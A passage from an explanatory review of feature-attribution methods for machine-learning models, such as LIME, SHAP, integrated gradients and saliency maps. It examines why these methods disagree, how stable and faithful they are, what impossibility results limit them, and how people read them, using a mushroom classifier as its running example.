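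For a neural network trained on the defendants' records, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants. Feature agreement was higher, but it is a weak test on this table because two lists of five features picked at random from the seven share 71% of their features on average, just under the 75% the researchers required for agreement.

Much of the disagreement was between two pairs of methods. The plain gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. This is expected from their definitions. If the column for prior convictions holds plain counts, gradient times input must give it a score of zero for a defendant with none. The plain gradient may give it the highest score, because one conviction would change the output a lot.

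The results for text and images varied more. For news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. For photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored patches of the image, and 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels. A single figure for how much explanation methods disagree would therefore mean little.

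In a second study, 25 people, about half of whom had taken part in the interviews, compared pairs of conflicting explanations for the defendants' network. When they saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 67% of the time it was on offer and gradient times input 7% of the time. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third were that the explanation matched their intuition. Matching intuition is a poor reason to choose an explanation when looking for faults. For the newsgroup classifier that relied on the word "Posting", the intuitive explanation would have been wrong. Fourteen participants said they met such conflicts in their own work. Half of them used personal rules of thumb to settle the conflicts, and five had no clear way to settle them.

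More recent comparisons found better agreement between SHAP and LIME on which features matter, but not on their order. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit risk, the two methods' global rankings shared eight of their top ten features. They put about 20 of the 28 pairs of shared features in the same order, compared with 14 expected by chance, and the feature LIME ranked first was eleventh in SHAP's ranking. *CID* (2025) found that SHAP, LIME and a counterfactual method mostly picked the same top four features on a diabetes dataset, while the new measure it introduced picked others.

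Attribution methods also often disagree when applied to language models. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) ranked a model's written explanations by how well they matched its attribution scores. Rankings based on LIME and on a form of integrated gradients put the same explanation first only about 20% of the time. Training the model to match one method's scores mostly did not improve its match with the other's.

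### Running the same method twice

Early studies that ran LIME repeatedly suggested it was unreliable. *S-LIME* (2021) reports running LIME 100 times on one case from a breast cancer dataset, classified by a forest of 500 trees. Each run drew 1,000 samples and selected five features, but only three features appeared consistently, and their order varied. *SAM* (2020) found that LIME's results for images also changed with the random seed, the number that determines which samples the program draws.

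LIME's scores vary less between runs when it uses more samples. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) explained a forest's predictions for 120 people in a census table with 12 features, using 5,000 LIME samples per run. Two runs for the same person had a median rank correlation of 0.944, and the same three features typically ranked highest. KernelSHAP was more consistent, with a median correlation of 0.997.

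Other tests of SHAP have produced much less consistent results. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a loan application that a neural network refused with high confidence. One run of SHAP ranked the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest. A second run, on the same network and application, ranked savings, checking account and credit history highest. This example was presumably chosen because it is striking, but the group found that the top features also changed substantially between runs for several datasets and types of model.

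The two studies' results probably differ because different things varied between runs. Patel's runs seem to have shared one set of 40 background records, from which KernelSHAP takes the values of hidden features, so only the choice of feature subsets was random. Hwang's group drew 100 new background records for each run. In the two-feature example, a draw with more odourless mushrooms raises both Shapley values, so odour still ranks first. With 16 features of similar importance, as a loan application may have, small shifts in the values can easily change their ranking.

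A larger sample reduces the noise, but halving it takes about four times as many samples. *BayLIME* (2020) notes that the extra predictions take a lot of computing time when the model is slow. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) mentions another remedy, fixing the random seed, which makes every run return the same scores but brings them no closer to the values that a very large sample would give. Summarising the background records as a few cluster averages also makes SHAP more repeatable, but Hwang and colleagues found that the resulting scores can be far from those based on all the training records. For mushrooms, the cluster averages would also contain fractional values for odour, which is a category.

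Larger samples don't make LIME explanations agree when their settings differ. *GLIME* (2023) compared LIME explanations that used different reference values for removed features. Fewer than 70% of the comparisons had the same top feature, even with more than 2,000 samples.

### Small changes to the input

Some researchers also expect similar inputs to get similar scores. Patel reports that David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola proposed measures of this and found that common methods did badly on them.

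Patel's main experiment kept the forest unchanged but replaced each person's age with the middle of an age range before the forest received it. With ten equal ranges, nobody's age changed by more than about four years. The median change in KernelSHAP's age score was 0.0012, or 3.4 times the noise, meaning the difference between two ordinary runs. With three ranges, ages changed by 6.4 years on average and the score changed by 0.0215, or 59 times the noise. That multiple is misleading because the noise was tiny, and the change in score is only about two percentage points of probability. The forest's classification changed for at most 5.8% of people, and the top three features usually stayed the same.

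LIME's age score changed by more than its own noise in only two of six versions of the test. This doesn't make LIME the better method. Shapley values have to add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, so any change in the prediction must change at least one of them, while LIME's intercept can change instead of its feature scores.

A good explanation should sometimes change sharply from one case to another. In the two-feature example, a foul odour adds 0.40 to the probability when the spores are chocolate and 0.80 when they are brown. A method that gave the odour the same score in both cases would look stable but would be wrong about the local effect in at least one of them.

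### Equally accurate models with different explanations

Even a repeatable method can give different scores for two equally accurate models. Models that do about equally well on a task form what researchers call the Rashomon set, named after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *Can we Agree?* (2023) defines it as all the models of a given kind whose training loss is below a chosen threshold. *VAR* (2025) traces the idea to the statistician Leo Breiman and says these sets are large because data contain noise and a finite number of records isn't enough to identify one best model.

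Redundant features are another reason, and the mushroom table has many. Mushroom 137 still had a 0.70 probability of being poisonous after it lost its foul odour, so the other features carried most of the same information. A random forest usually picks each question from only a few randomly selected columns, so many of its trees start with a feature other than odour. Training a new forest without the odour column would show how well the other 21 features can replace it. Similarly, only one of Ustun and Rudin's two readable models of these records counts chocolate spores.

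Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, looked for such cases in 24 datasets. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons between models that gave the same verdicts, the rank correlation of the SHAP scores was below 0.5. Two tree-based models usually had similar scores, while a tree-based and a linear model often did not. In one example, both kinds of model rated a defendant high-risk, but the main reason was prior convictions in one and age in the other.

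The comparison matched the models' predicted classes but not their probabilities. Two models can both classify a mushroom as poisonous with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.99, and their SHAP scores then add up to different totals. Thackshanaramana also offers a proof that models of the same type converge on the same scores as the data grow, but redundant features are a counterexample. Without the eight mixed mushrooms in the two-feature example, a tree that uses only odour and a tree that uses only spores would always agree, however many more mushrooms one added, but the marginal Shapley values would still go to odour in the first tree and to spores in the second.

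Retraining the same type of model can also change the explanation. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) trained text classifiers with 100 seeds and found that many explanations depended on the seed. In the study by Hwang and colleagues, retraining generally changed the explanations more than using a new set of background records did on small datasets, and less on large ones.

For decision trees, researchers can sometimes list the whole Rashomon set. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compared the global feature ranking from the best tree with the ranking from at least 10,000 near-best ones. On a bank dataset, the two rankings had a slightly negative correlation of −0.22. The combined ranking from the best 100 trees was much closer to the ranking from the larger set, with a correlation of 0.64. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*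 (2024) describes a related approach that reports the range of a feature's importance across all the good models instead of one number.

A range of scores across models is useful to someone who wants to know which features indicate poison in general. But a loan applicant refused by a bank needs the scores for the model the bank used, even if the reasons would differ under another model.

### Does disagreement discredit the scores?

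One response to these problems is to combine the methods. *MESD* (2026) rescales each method's scores to a common total and takes a weighted average. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) lists several other schemes, including AGREE, which weights scores by each explainer's confidence, and PEAR, which trains for agreement between explainers. The paper criticizes them all for assuming that agreement is desirable and achievable.

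Averaging repeated runs of one method is sensible because it reduces noise, but it is harder to justify averaging scores from methods that measure different things. In the two-feature example, the odour has 80% of the total under the narrowest LIME kernel and 53% under conditional replacement. The average, 66%, measures neither what happens when the odour changes nor how much the odour alone reveals about the prediction.

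Critics conclude from the disagreements that the scores are unreliable, and worry that an organisation could pick the explanation it likes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* replies that a plain gradient and KernelSHAP calculate different quantities, so it would be strange if they agreed. On this view, a disagreement is informative only if both methods explain the same output and fill in hidden features in the same way. The reply accounts for the pattern in the gradient methods and for every row of the mushroom comparison, but not for the refused loan, where the same method gave two different lists. It also does little for people who receive a list of scores without being told what the scores measure.

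Scores also vary in accuracy. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) tested methods on artificial tables for which the researchers knew how much each feature contributed. LIME was the best at finding the top features when the effects were linear, but when they were nonlinear, its rank correlation with the true order fell to 0.36 on one table and 0.23 on another.

When two methods disagree, a user can tell whether the cause is an error or a difference in what they measure by setting both to measure the same quantity. KernelSHAP with all the subsets and interventional TreeSHAP should return identical scores for a forest if both use the same background records and explain the same output. If the scores still differ, one of the programs is wrong. When the methods measure different quantities, the user can check what each score implies about the model's output. LIME's score of 0.40 implies that the foul mushroom would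 have a probability of 0.60 without its odour, which is correct.

Two methods' scores for the same feature are more suspicious when they have opposite signs than when they differ only in size. If replacing a foul odour with any other always lowers a forest's predicted probability that a mushroom is poisonous, LIME and marginal Shapley values should both give the foul odour a positive score. A negative score from either would indicate noise or a fault. But if the odour's effect changes direction depending on the other features, both signs can be correct.

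In Li and colleagues' mushroom example, their causal scores, LIME and Shapley values shared three of the four single features, but the signs conflicted. LIME's score for the mushroom having a smell counted against the forest's verdict. The researchers call that score "strong but inconsistent", though a feature can count against a verdict without any error. For instance, if the mushroom smelled of almonds and the forest called it edible, having a smell could well have counted towards poisonous.

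To settle the question, one can give the forest the same mushroom with no odour, then repeat the change with different values for the other features. The test has to set the old odour's column to 0 and the "none" column to 1. LIME seems to have received one-hot columns here, so its score may be based partly on mushrooms with two odours.

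## Whether scores predict how the model behaves

A reader will probably take "odour = foul, +0.35" to mean that the probability of poisonous would be 0.35 lower without the foul odour. This is easy to check in the two-feature example, where the foul mushroom with chocolate spores has a probability of 1.00. The table shows what a reader would predict by subtracting each method's scores from that probability.

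| Source of the scores | Odour becomes none | Spore print becomes brown | Both change |
|---|---|---|---|
| model's real output | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| LIME, all samples count equally | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| plain gradient | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| integrated gradients, odourless and brown reference | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| integrated gradients, population average as reference | 0.688 | 0.868 | 0.556 |
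| Shapley values, marginal replacement | 0.648 | 0.828 | 0.476 |
| Shapley values, conditional replacement | 0.723 | 0.753 | 0.476 |

No row can be right in all three columns, because the separate drops of 0.40 and 0.10 don't add up to the joint drop of 0.90. When only the odour changes, equal-weight LIME and integrated gradients from the odourless reference both predict an edible mushroom, but the model still calls it poisonous. The plain gradient is exact for single changes, but only because this model is linear in each feature when the other stays fixed. On a curved model, it would be exact only for tiny changes.

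Integrated gradients is exact when both features change because its scores add up to the difference between the model's predictions for this mushroom and the reference, and changing both features produces the reference. A user who cares about one change could therefore choose the changed mushroom as the reference. If only one feature differs, though, its score is just the difference between the two predictions, which the user could get by running the model twice.

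The Shapley values add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction, so subtracting both gives the average, 0.476. This is the correct expected prediction if both features take the values of a randomly drawn mushroom. The individual scores don't have such a simple meaning. Replacing only the odour with a random mushroom's lowers the expected prediction to 0.76, not the 0.648 given by subtracting the odour's score, because that score (0.352) averages the odour's effect when the spore print is known (0.240) and when it isn't (0.464). Each of these numbers correctly measures something, but most of them don't measure the effect of changing a feature.

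### An impossibility theorem

With only two features, a reader can learn to allow for such differences. But *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Blair Bilodeau and colleagues, 2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024) proves that in general the scores may not contain the information needed to predict how the model behaves.

The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, meaning they obey the sum rule and the additivity condition, as SHAP and integrated gradients do. It also assumes that the features vary continuously and that the model could be any member of a fairly rich class, a condition neural networks easily meet. Under these assumptions, using the scores to infer how the model behaves near an input is no better than random guessing in the worst case.

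The proof works because a complete method has to take account of the model's outputs far from the input, and these can be almost anything. Suppose a model uses only stalk height, and heights in the population are spread evenly from 0 to 10 cm. The mushroom to explain has an 8 cm stalk and a predicted probability of 0.60.

- Model A's probability rises from 0.55 at 7 cm to 0.65 at 9 cm.
- Model B's probability falls from 0.65 at 7 cm to 0.55 at 9 cm.
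- Outside this range, both models return 0.30, apart from a very short, steep stretch at each edge.

Both models have an average prediction of 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.36, so the Shapley value of stalk height is +0.24 in both. Integrated gradients with a 2 cm stalk as the reference gives +0.30 in both. Yet a slightly taller stalk raises model A's prediction that the mushroom is poisonous and lowers model B's. Any rule that uses only the score to say whether the prediction rises or falls gives the same answer for both models, so it is wrong about one of them. If the rule guesses at random, its chances of being right about A and about B add up to 1, as they would for a coin toss.

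The Shapley value can also change when the models' outputs within 1 cm of the mushroom stay the same. If the models returned 0.70 instead of 0.30 outside the range, the value would change from +0.24 to −0.08.

Scores may still be useful for a typical trained model, because the theorem covers only the worst case. Models A and B are contrived, and such examples are harder to construct with a network whose output changes smoothly over the whole range of heights.

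A user can avoid the theorem's limits in several ways. The plain gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it, and it correctly shows whether a tiny change raises or lowers the output. A user can also run the model on changed inputs, and Bilodeau and colleagues report that repeated model evaluations can outperform more complex attribution methods. Here, two predictions, for stalks of 7.9 and 8.1 cm, settle the question, whereas KernelSHAP would need thousands and might not settle it. Knowing more about the model also helps. If the model is known to be linear, for instance, a user can work out a feature's weight from its marginal Shapley value and its difference from its average, unless that difference is zero.

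The theorem doesn't apply directly to the mushroom table, because odour has no values between "foul" and "none". But scores can fail to determine the model's behaviour there too. The additive model had the same Shapley values as the original model but classified the mushroom differently without the foul odour.

### How much an explanation narrows things down

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) examines more broadly how much someone learns about a model from an explanation, beyond the prediction itself.

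One definition of an informative explanation starts with the set of all models that the user considers possible. Learning the prediction for one input removes every model that disagrees with it, and learning the explanation removes every model that would have a different explanation. The explanation is informative if the second step removes enough models to lower the set's Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well the models in a set can fit random labels.

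If the user knows that the model is linear, the gradient is informative because it and the prediction together determine the model completely. If the model may also have tiny, steep wiggles around a straight line, the gradient might reflect only a wiggle and is no longer informative. For decision trees three levels deep, the gradient is almost always zero, which rules out only the very few trees with a boundary exactly at the input.

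SHAP scores and anchors are also uninformative for decision trees in general, but they are informative for shallow trees. Counterfactuals become informative if the model's output can change only at a limited rate. Günther and colleagues conclude that current local explanations are "meaningless" unless a developer confirms that the model has such a property or shows that the explanation holds for a whole region around the input.

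That conclusion seems too strong. By the same standard, even a direct query can be uninformative. Learning that a continuous model returns 0.58 for a stalk of 7.9 cm fixes one more point but doesn't constrain the model's output elsewhere, even though that value may be exactly what the user wanted to know. Many of the proofs also assume continuous features. In a table with a finite number of possible mushrooms, each further output narrows down what the model could be. Still, the practical advice is sound that a bank publishing scores should also state how simple or smooth its model is.

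### Every method fits some neighbourhood

Scores from different methods measure different things, partly because many methods fit a simple model to the black-box model over different sets of inputs. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han et al., 2022) shows how. LIME fits its linear model over thousands of perturbed samples, KernelSHAP over subsets of known features, and the gradient over a vanishingly small area around the input. In this view, a method is defined by its neighbourhood (the inputs it fits over) and by how it measures errors.

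They then prove what they call a no free lunch theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any simple model can achieve over all inputs. However well an explanation fits in one neighbourhood of an input, its worst error is at least d in some other neighbourhood of that input. To prove this, they find the input where the explanation is most wrong and use the straight line from the original input to that one as the new neighbourhood.

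In the two-feature example, d is 0.10. A linear model with an intercept of 0.20 and weights of 0.60 and 0.30 is off by exactly 0.10 for each of the four kinds of mushroom, and no linear model has a smaller worst error. The explanation with weights of 0.40 and 0.10 has no error for mushrooms with one feature changed, but is off by 0.40 when both features change. Equal-weight LIME has some error for every kind of mushroom, and its worst error is 0.144.

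The theorem needs no assumptions about the black-box model, but it is fairly weak, because an explanation may fail in a neighbourhood that nobody cares about. The theorem's straight line may also pass through inputs that don't exist, such as a mushroom whose odour is half foul. It therefore helps to decide which changes matter before choosing a method.

### Irrelevant features with high scores

Logicians have a different objection to Shapley values. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose values guarantee that prediction, and irrelevant otherwise. They expected irrelevant features to score zero and relevant ones to have nonzero scores. They searched functions of three and four yes-or-no features and found violations of both expectations, including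 irrelevant features that scored higher than relevant ones.

An invented mushroom classifier shows how this happens. It has the same pattern of relevant and irrelevant features as a decision tree in *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023). The classifier returns 1 (poisonous) if a mushroom grew wild and has at least one of three warning signs: a foul odour, a green spore print or narrow gills. Otherwise it returns 0 (edible). The mushroom in this example grew wild and has none of the signs, so the classifier returns 0.

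The only minimal sufficient set is the absence of all three signs, so "grew wild" is irrelevant. If all three are absent, the mushroom is edible wherever it grew. If even one sign is unknown, knowing that the mushroom grew wild does not guarantee the verdict.

Huang and Marques-Silva compute the Shapley values by treating all combinations of feature values as equally likely. Here, 7 of the 16 combinations are poisonous, so the average is 0.4375. The credit for "grew wild" depends on how many of the absent signs are already known.

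| Signs already known to be absent | Expected prediction, origin unknown | Expected prediction, known to be wild | Credit for "grew wild" |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.4375 | 0.875 | 0.4375 |
| one | 0.375 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| two | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| all three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each of these four cases makes up a quarter of the orders, so the score for "grew wild" is about +0.27. The scores must add up to −0.4375, which leaves about −0.23 for each absent sign. The irrelevant feature therefore has the largest score.

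Defenders of Shapley values can point out that the score is a correct Shapley value. In this model, a wild mushroom is more likely to be poisonous until someone has checked all three signs, and the positive score means that "grew wild" counted against the verdict. The score also satisfies the dummy condition, because the classifier uses this feature for other mushrooms.

Taking the sign into account doesn't resolve every case. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), by the same two researchers, includes a function of four features in which an irrelevant feature scores 1/12 and a relevant one scores exactly zero. Learning the relevant feature's value raises the expected prediction in some orders and lowers it equally in others, so its credits cancel out. The paper proves that such functions exist for any number of features above two or three, but it doesn't show how often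 trained classifiers behave this way. The examples show only that the scores can be a poor guide to which features appear in rules, so the paper goes too far in calling its results decisive against Shapley values as a basis for feature scores in general. Shapley values can still be used to divide up a gap in probability, though they shouldn't be used to find out what guarantees a verdict.

The 2023 search also tested the SHAP library on 3,200 cases from six datasets. The library ranked all the features in the same order as the exact Shapley values in only 113 cases, or 3.5%. Its errors may be smaller than this figure suggests, since a tiny error is enough to swap two nearly tied features.

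To repair the scores, Huang and Marques-Silva suggest listing all the minimal sufficient sets and ranking features by how often they occur in them, with more weight for smaller sets. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) keeps Shapley's formula and attributes the problem to v, the function that gives the expected prediction for each set of known features. It sets out properties that a better v should have and proposes simple changes to the SHAP library that satisfy some of them.

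A natural choice is to set v to 1 if the known features guarantee the verdict and 0 if they don't. In the wild mushroom example, each absent sign then scores 1/3 and "grew wild" scores zero. For the original foul mushroom with chocolate spores, both features score 0.5, because either one guarantees the verdict. These scores no longer show that the odour moves the probability more than the spores do. According to the paper, scores based on its replacements for v are likely to be at least as hard to compute as the usual ones.

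### Deleting the top features

With a real model, researchers cannot compare every score with every possible change, so they use summary tests of fidelity. The most common ones delete features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* defines comprehensiveness as the drop in the prediction when the top-scoring features are removed, and sufficiency as the drop when only those features are kept. A good explanation should produce a large drop in the first test and a small one in the second.

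The two tests can favour opposite explanations, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) warns that fidelity measures in general can do this. Suppose a model starts at a probability of 0.1, adds 0.7 if a mushroom has a foul odour, a green spore print or both, and adds 0.2 if it has narrow gills. A mushroom with all three features gets a probability of 1.0. One explanation ranks the foul odour first, and another ranks the narrow gills first.

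| Top feature | Drop when it goes (should be large) | Drop when only it stays (should be small) |
|---|---|---|
| foul odour | 0 | 0.2 |
| narrow gills | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The gills do better on the first test, because the green spore print makes up for the missing odour, but the odour does better on the second. The developer of a new method could therefore make it look good by choosing the test on which it does better.

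The replacement for a deleted feature matters as much when testing scores as when calculating them. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) finds that the ranking of methods in deletion tests, and in insertion tests that add features back, depends heavily on the replacement. In the two-feature example, if the replacements come from an odourless mushroom with brown spores, removing the odour lowers the probability by 0.40 and removing the spore print lowers it by 0.10. If they come from a foul mushroom with brown spores, removing the odour doesn't change the probability, and an explanation that puts the spore print first does best in the deletion test. A method also has an unfair advantage if it uses the same replacement as the test.

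Another test checks whether the scores add up to the difference between two predictions. Shapley values and integrated gradients pass by design, so for these methods the test can reveal calculation errors but not whether the division among the features makes sense.

Deletion also creates inputs that are unfamiliar to the model. ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) addresses this by deleting the top-scoring features from the training data too and training a new model. If accuracy falls a lot, those features were important. But the new model isn't the one the scores explain. A forest retrained without odour could probably still classify nearly every mushroom correctly, so odour would look unimportant even if the original forest relied on it heavily.

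*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) accounts for this problem in its definition of fidelity. Scores must predict the effects of a stated set of changes within a stated tolerance, and the model must have trained on inputs with such changes. This standard is sensible, and a developer could meet it by hiding random features during training, but most existing classifiers would fail the second condition.

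### Randomising the network

A cruder test doesn't involve deletion. Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that an explanation should change when the model does. For the function w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient scores are w₁ and w₂, so changing the weights changes the scores. They applied this reasoning to image networks, whose scores are usually shown as a saliency map, a picture in which the important pixels stand out. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, either layer by layer until none of the original weights remained or in just one layer, leaving the others as trained, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels, so that it had no real relationship between images and labels to learn.

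*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the methods tested fully passed. For a handwritten zero, most methods produced much the same map for a properly trained network as for one trained on random labels. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, lists guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM among the methods whose maps hardly depended on the network. Both had done well in other tests. Their maps mostly traced the outlines of objects, and people are likely to find a neat outline convincing even if the network didn't use it.

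The results depend on the comparison method and the images. The researchers used rank correlation and two measures of image similarity, and some maps that looked nearly the same to a person differed on these measures. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) placed two objects in each image, such as a digit and a shape, and trained networks to recognise one or the other. On these tasks, both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and their maps differed clearly from those of a random network. When an image has a single object on an empty background, there may be little else for a map to highlight, whatever the network's weights are.

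Failing a suitable task is therefore good evidence against a method, but passing is only weak evidence for it. Every method in the table at the start of this section would give different scores for a different mushroom model, yet most of them mispredict what the model does without the odour.

### Data with known answers

Researchers can also test the scores on datasets built so that they know which features matter, but they must first define what "matter" means. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that a feature with a nonzero score should at least have a statistical association with the label. They show that LIME, Shapley values, integrated gradients and counterfactuals can all violate this condition.

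The violations involve suppressor variables, which help a model without being related to the label. Suppose a device measures how dark a spore print is, but the reading also depends on the lamp. Let y be 1 for a poisonous mushroom and −1 for an edible one, and let x₂ be how much brighter the lamp is than usual. If the device returns x₁ = y − x₂, the best model is x₁ + x₂, which recovers y exactly, even though the lamp's brightness alone is unrelated to whether the mushroom is poisonous.

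A poisonous mushroom under a lamp with x₂ = 2 gives a reading of −1. If both classes are equally common, both features average zero, so the marginal Shapley values are −1 for the reading and +2 for the lamp. A person could easily conclude that bright lamps indicate poison.

Deletion tests don't reveal this. Setting the lamp's value to its average of 0 changes the output from 1 to −1, so the test confirms that the lamp is important. Retraining doesn't reveal it either, because a new model without the lamp's value makes more mistakes. Readable models have the same problem, since the lamp has a weight of 1 in a formula anyone can read. Haufe and colleagues suggest methods that relate each feature separately to the model's output, which would give the lamp a score of zero here.

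How serious this is depends on what the scores are for. The lamp's score describes the model correctly, because raising the lamp's entry by 1 and leaving the reading alone raises the output by 1. With a real mushroom on the device, a brighter lamp would also lower the reading, and the output would stay the same. Someone repairing the program needs to know the first effect. Such a score would mislead a biologist looking for signs of poison, or an auditor who assumed that a score for sex or race must reflect discrimination, since the model might be using that feature to cancel its influence on another feature.

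Artificial data can also show how accurate a method is under different conditions. In the tests for *AGOP-IxG*, no method was best in every setting. The paper recommends that software let users choose the method and see how accurate it was in tests, rather than choosing one for them by convention.

### Recent tests on trained models

*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) comes close to checking the common reading of a score on real tabular data. It computed feature scores for many nearly equally accurate models of California house prices and of wine quality, then compared the scores with the changes in the models' predictions. It measured the rank correlation between the two, which would be about 0 for random scores, and how often the changes were not proportional to the scores.

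| Test | Houses, SHAP | Houses, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rank correlation | 0.626 | 0.711 | 0.290 | 0.313 |
| changes not proportional to scores | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

The scores were clearly better than chance at showing which features have large effects, at least for the houses. They were much worse at showing how large the effects are. The wine table has 11 correlated chemical measurements, and there even the ranking was only a rough guide. The mushroom table also has many correlated features, so it may be closer to the wine table in this respect.

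For language models, *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared scores for 116 internal features with the effects of changing those features' activity. With a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the features, SHAP and integrated gradients gave identical results. The size of their scores correlated at 0.256 with the size of the real effects, but the correlation for direction was −0.054, which is indistinguishable from zero. The probe's own weights predicted direction much better, with a correlation of 0.410. With a small neural network instead, the correlations for size were 0.279 for SHAP and 0.278 for integrated gradients, and no method reliably predicted direction.

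Part of the mismatch came from the test. The scores referred to the last token of the text, and they matched the effects better when the researchers changed only that token than when they changed every token. Even then, knowing that a feature had a positive score was little help in predicting whether increasing its activity would raise or lower the model's output.

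## Whether people decide better with scores

A score that describes a model correctly can still be useless to someone who misreads it, so researchers have also tested explanations on people. They test whether people can predict what a model will do, notice when it is wrong, and make good decisions with its help. Doing well at one of these tasks doesn't guarantee doing well at the others. For example, someone who can predict every output of a mushroom classifier will still eat a poisonous mushroom if they trust the classifier when it labels that mushroom edible.

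### Thirty-nine people and fourteen slides

In *User-centric evaluation of explainability of AI with and for humans* (2024), Bobek, Rak and colleagues interviewed 39 people in Poland about explanations of a mushroom classifier. Thirteen were mushroom experts, most of them officially certified to identify mushrooms. Eight were students in computing subjects and 18 in the social sciences and humanities, including psychology and journalism.

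The classifier consisted of boosted trees and used Wagner's newer table of 61,069 records, which covers 173 species. According to *Dataset resulting from the user study on comprehensibility of explainable AI algorithms*, it trained on 70% of the records and reached an accuracy of 99.97%. The participants saw 14 slides, which included statistics about the data, a SHAP waterfall chart, a SHAP swarm plot (with a dot for each mushroom and feature), a LIME chart, anchors for both classes and a counterfactual.

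The interviews used a think-aloud method, in which people say what they are thinking while they work. This lets an interviewer hear where someone misreads a chart, even if their final answer is right. The students first listened to a recording of someone thinking aloud about an unrelated website. They then answered up to 17 questions about the slides. If they fell silent, the interviewer asked a neutral question, such as what they were looking at. They also classified three mushrooms, ranked the slides by usefulness and removed any they didn't need. The researchers later tagged the transcripts with themes such as trust and confusion.

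The social science and humanities students found the slides legible but hard to understand. The computing students understood more, with some effort. Both groups tended to look at the charts without connecting them to the records behind them or to real mushrooms. Some students would have trusted the AI over their own knowledge of mushrooms, while others suspected that ChatGPT had invented the data. Bobek and colleagues caution that the interviewers were teachers at the students' university, which may have affected what the students said.

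The experts made a different mistake by using the charts to judge the data and mostly ignoring the model. When a chart conflicted with what they knew about mushrooms, they stopped interpreting it, and some talked about fungal biology instead. In about three quarters of the expert interviews, they speculated about how the classifier had assigned mushrooms to species, although it only predicts whether a mushroom is edible.

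Most people in all three groups said these were the most difficult data visualisations they had ever seen. The students liked the anchors best. None of them removed the anchor slides, and four from the social sciences and humanities moved them earlier in the presentation.

Some of the confusion probably came from the slides. The legend of the swarm plot wrongly described zero as the boundary between features of significant and minor importance. Zero separates scores that push the prediction towards poisonous from scores that push it towards edible, so a dot far to the left of zero is important too. The researchers had also averaged the LIME scores over many mushrooms and left out features whose average was near zero, so the LIME chart wasn't a local explanation. The interviews therefore provide little evidence about how well people understand an ordinary LIME list for one mushroom.

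The students classified three mushrooms, two edible and one inedible or poisonous. The experts didn't do this task. Bobek and colleagues published the students' answers in a public dataset, *XAI-FUNGI*, but their two papers don't report how many were correct. Even a high success rate would be hard to interpret, because a student who called every mushroom edible would get two out of three right, and no comparison group classified the mushrooms without explanations.

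### What a score says about a mushroom

For each slide, the interviewers asked what the participant learned from it about distinguishing edible mushrooms from inedible or poisonous ones. All the experts objected that toxicity depends on the species, not on any single trait such as a white cap. A forager uses many traits together to identify the species, then relies on what people already know about it.

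The scores describe the model, so the experts' objection doesn't show that the scores are wrong, even though the experts are right about mushrooms. "Spore print = green, +0.20" means that the green entry raised the model's output for this mushroom, in whatever sense the method defines. This can be true even if the model is wrong about the mushroom. The experts sensibly refused to read the scores as facts about mushrooms, which the interviewers' question had encouraged people to do.

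To learn something about mushrooms from the score, a reader would also need to know that the model is right about mushrooms like this one and that it uses the trait because the trait is related to poison. The second condition can fail even in an accurate model. In the spore print reader example, the lamp's brightness had a high score only because it corrected another measurement.

The accuracy of 99.97% doesn't establish the first condition either. Each species has hundreds of records, and the researchers split the records at random, so almost certainly every species in the test set was also in the training set. The classifier may have learned combinations of traits typical of these 173 species, much as the experts do, and could then fail on a species that wasn't in the training set. Feature scores would make this hard to notice because they divide the effect of a combination among the individual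 traits, whereas an anchor at least keeps the traits together.

### Predicting what the model will do

In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) measured understanding more directly by asking 340 people online to predict a model's output. One of their two models was a small neural network that classified mushrooms from six features with 78.2% accuracy. The other rated wines. The researchers called the classes "Type 1" and "Type 2", so knowing about mushrooms or wine didn't help.

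One group received a decision tree that imitated the network, another received a table of weights to multiply by the feature values, and a third received either one at random. The explanations were global, unlike SHAP or LIME scores. Participants saw the explanation in some trials and had to work from memory in others.

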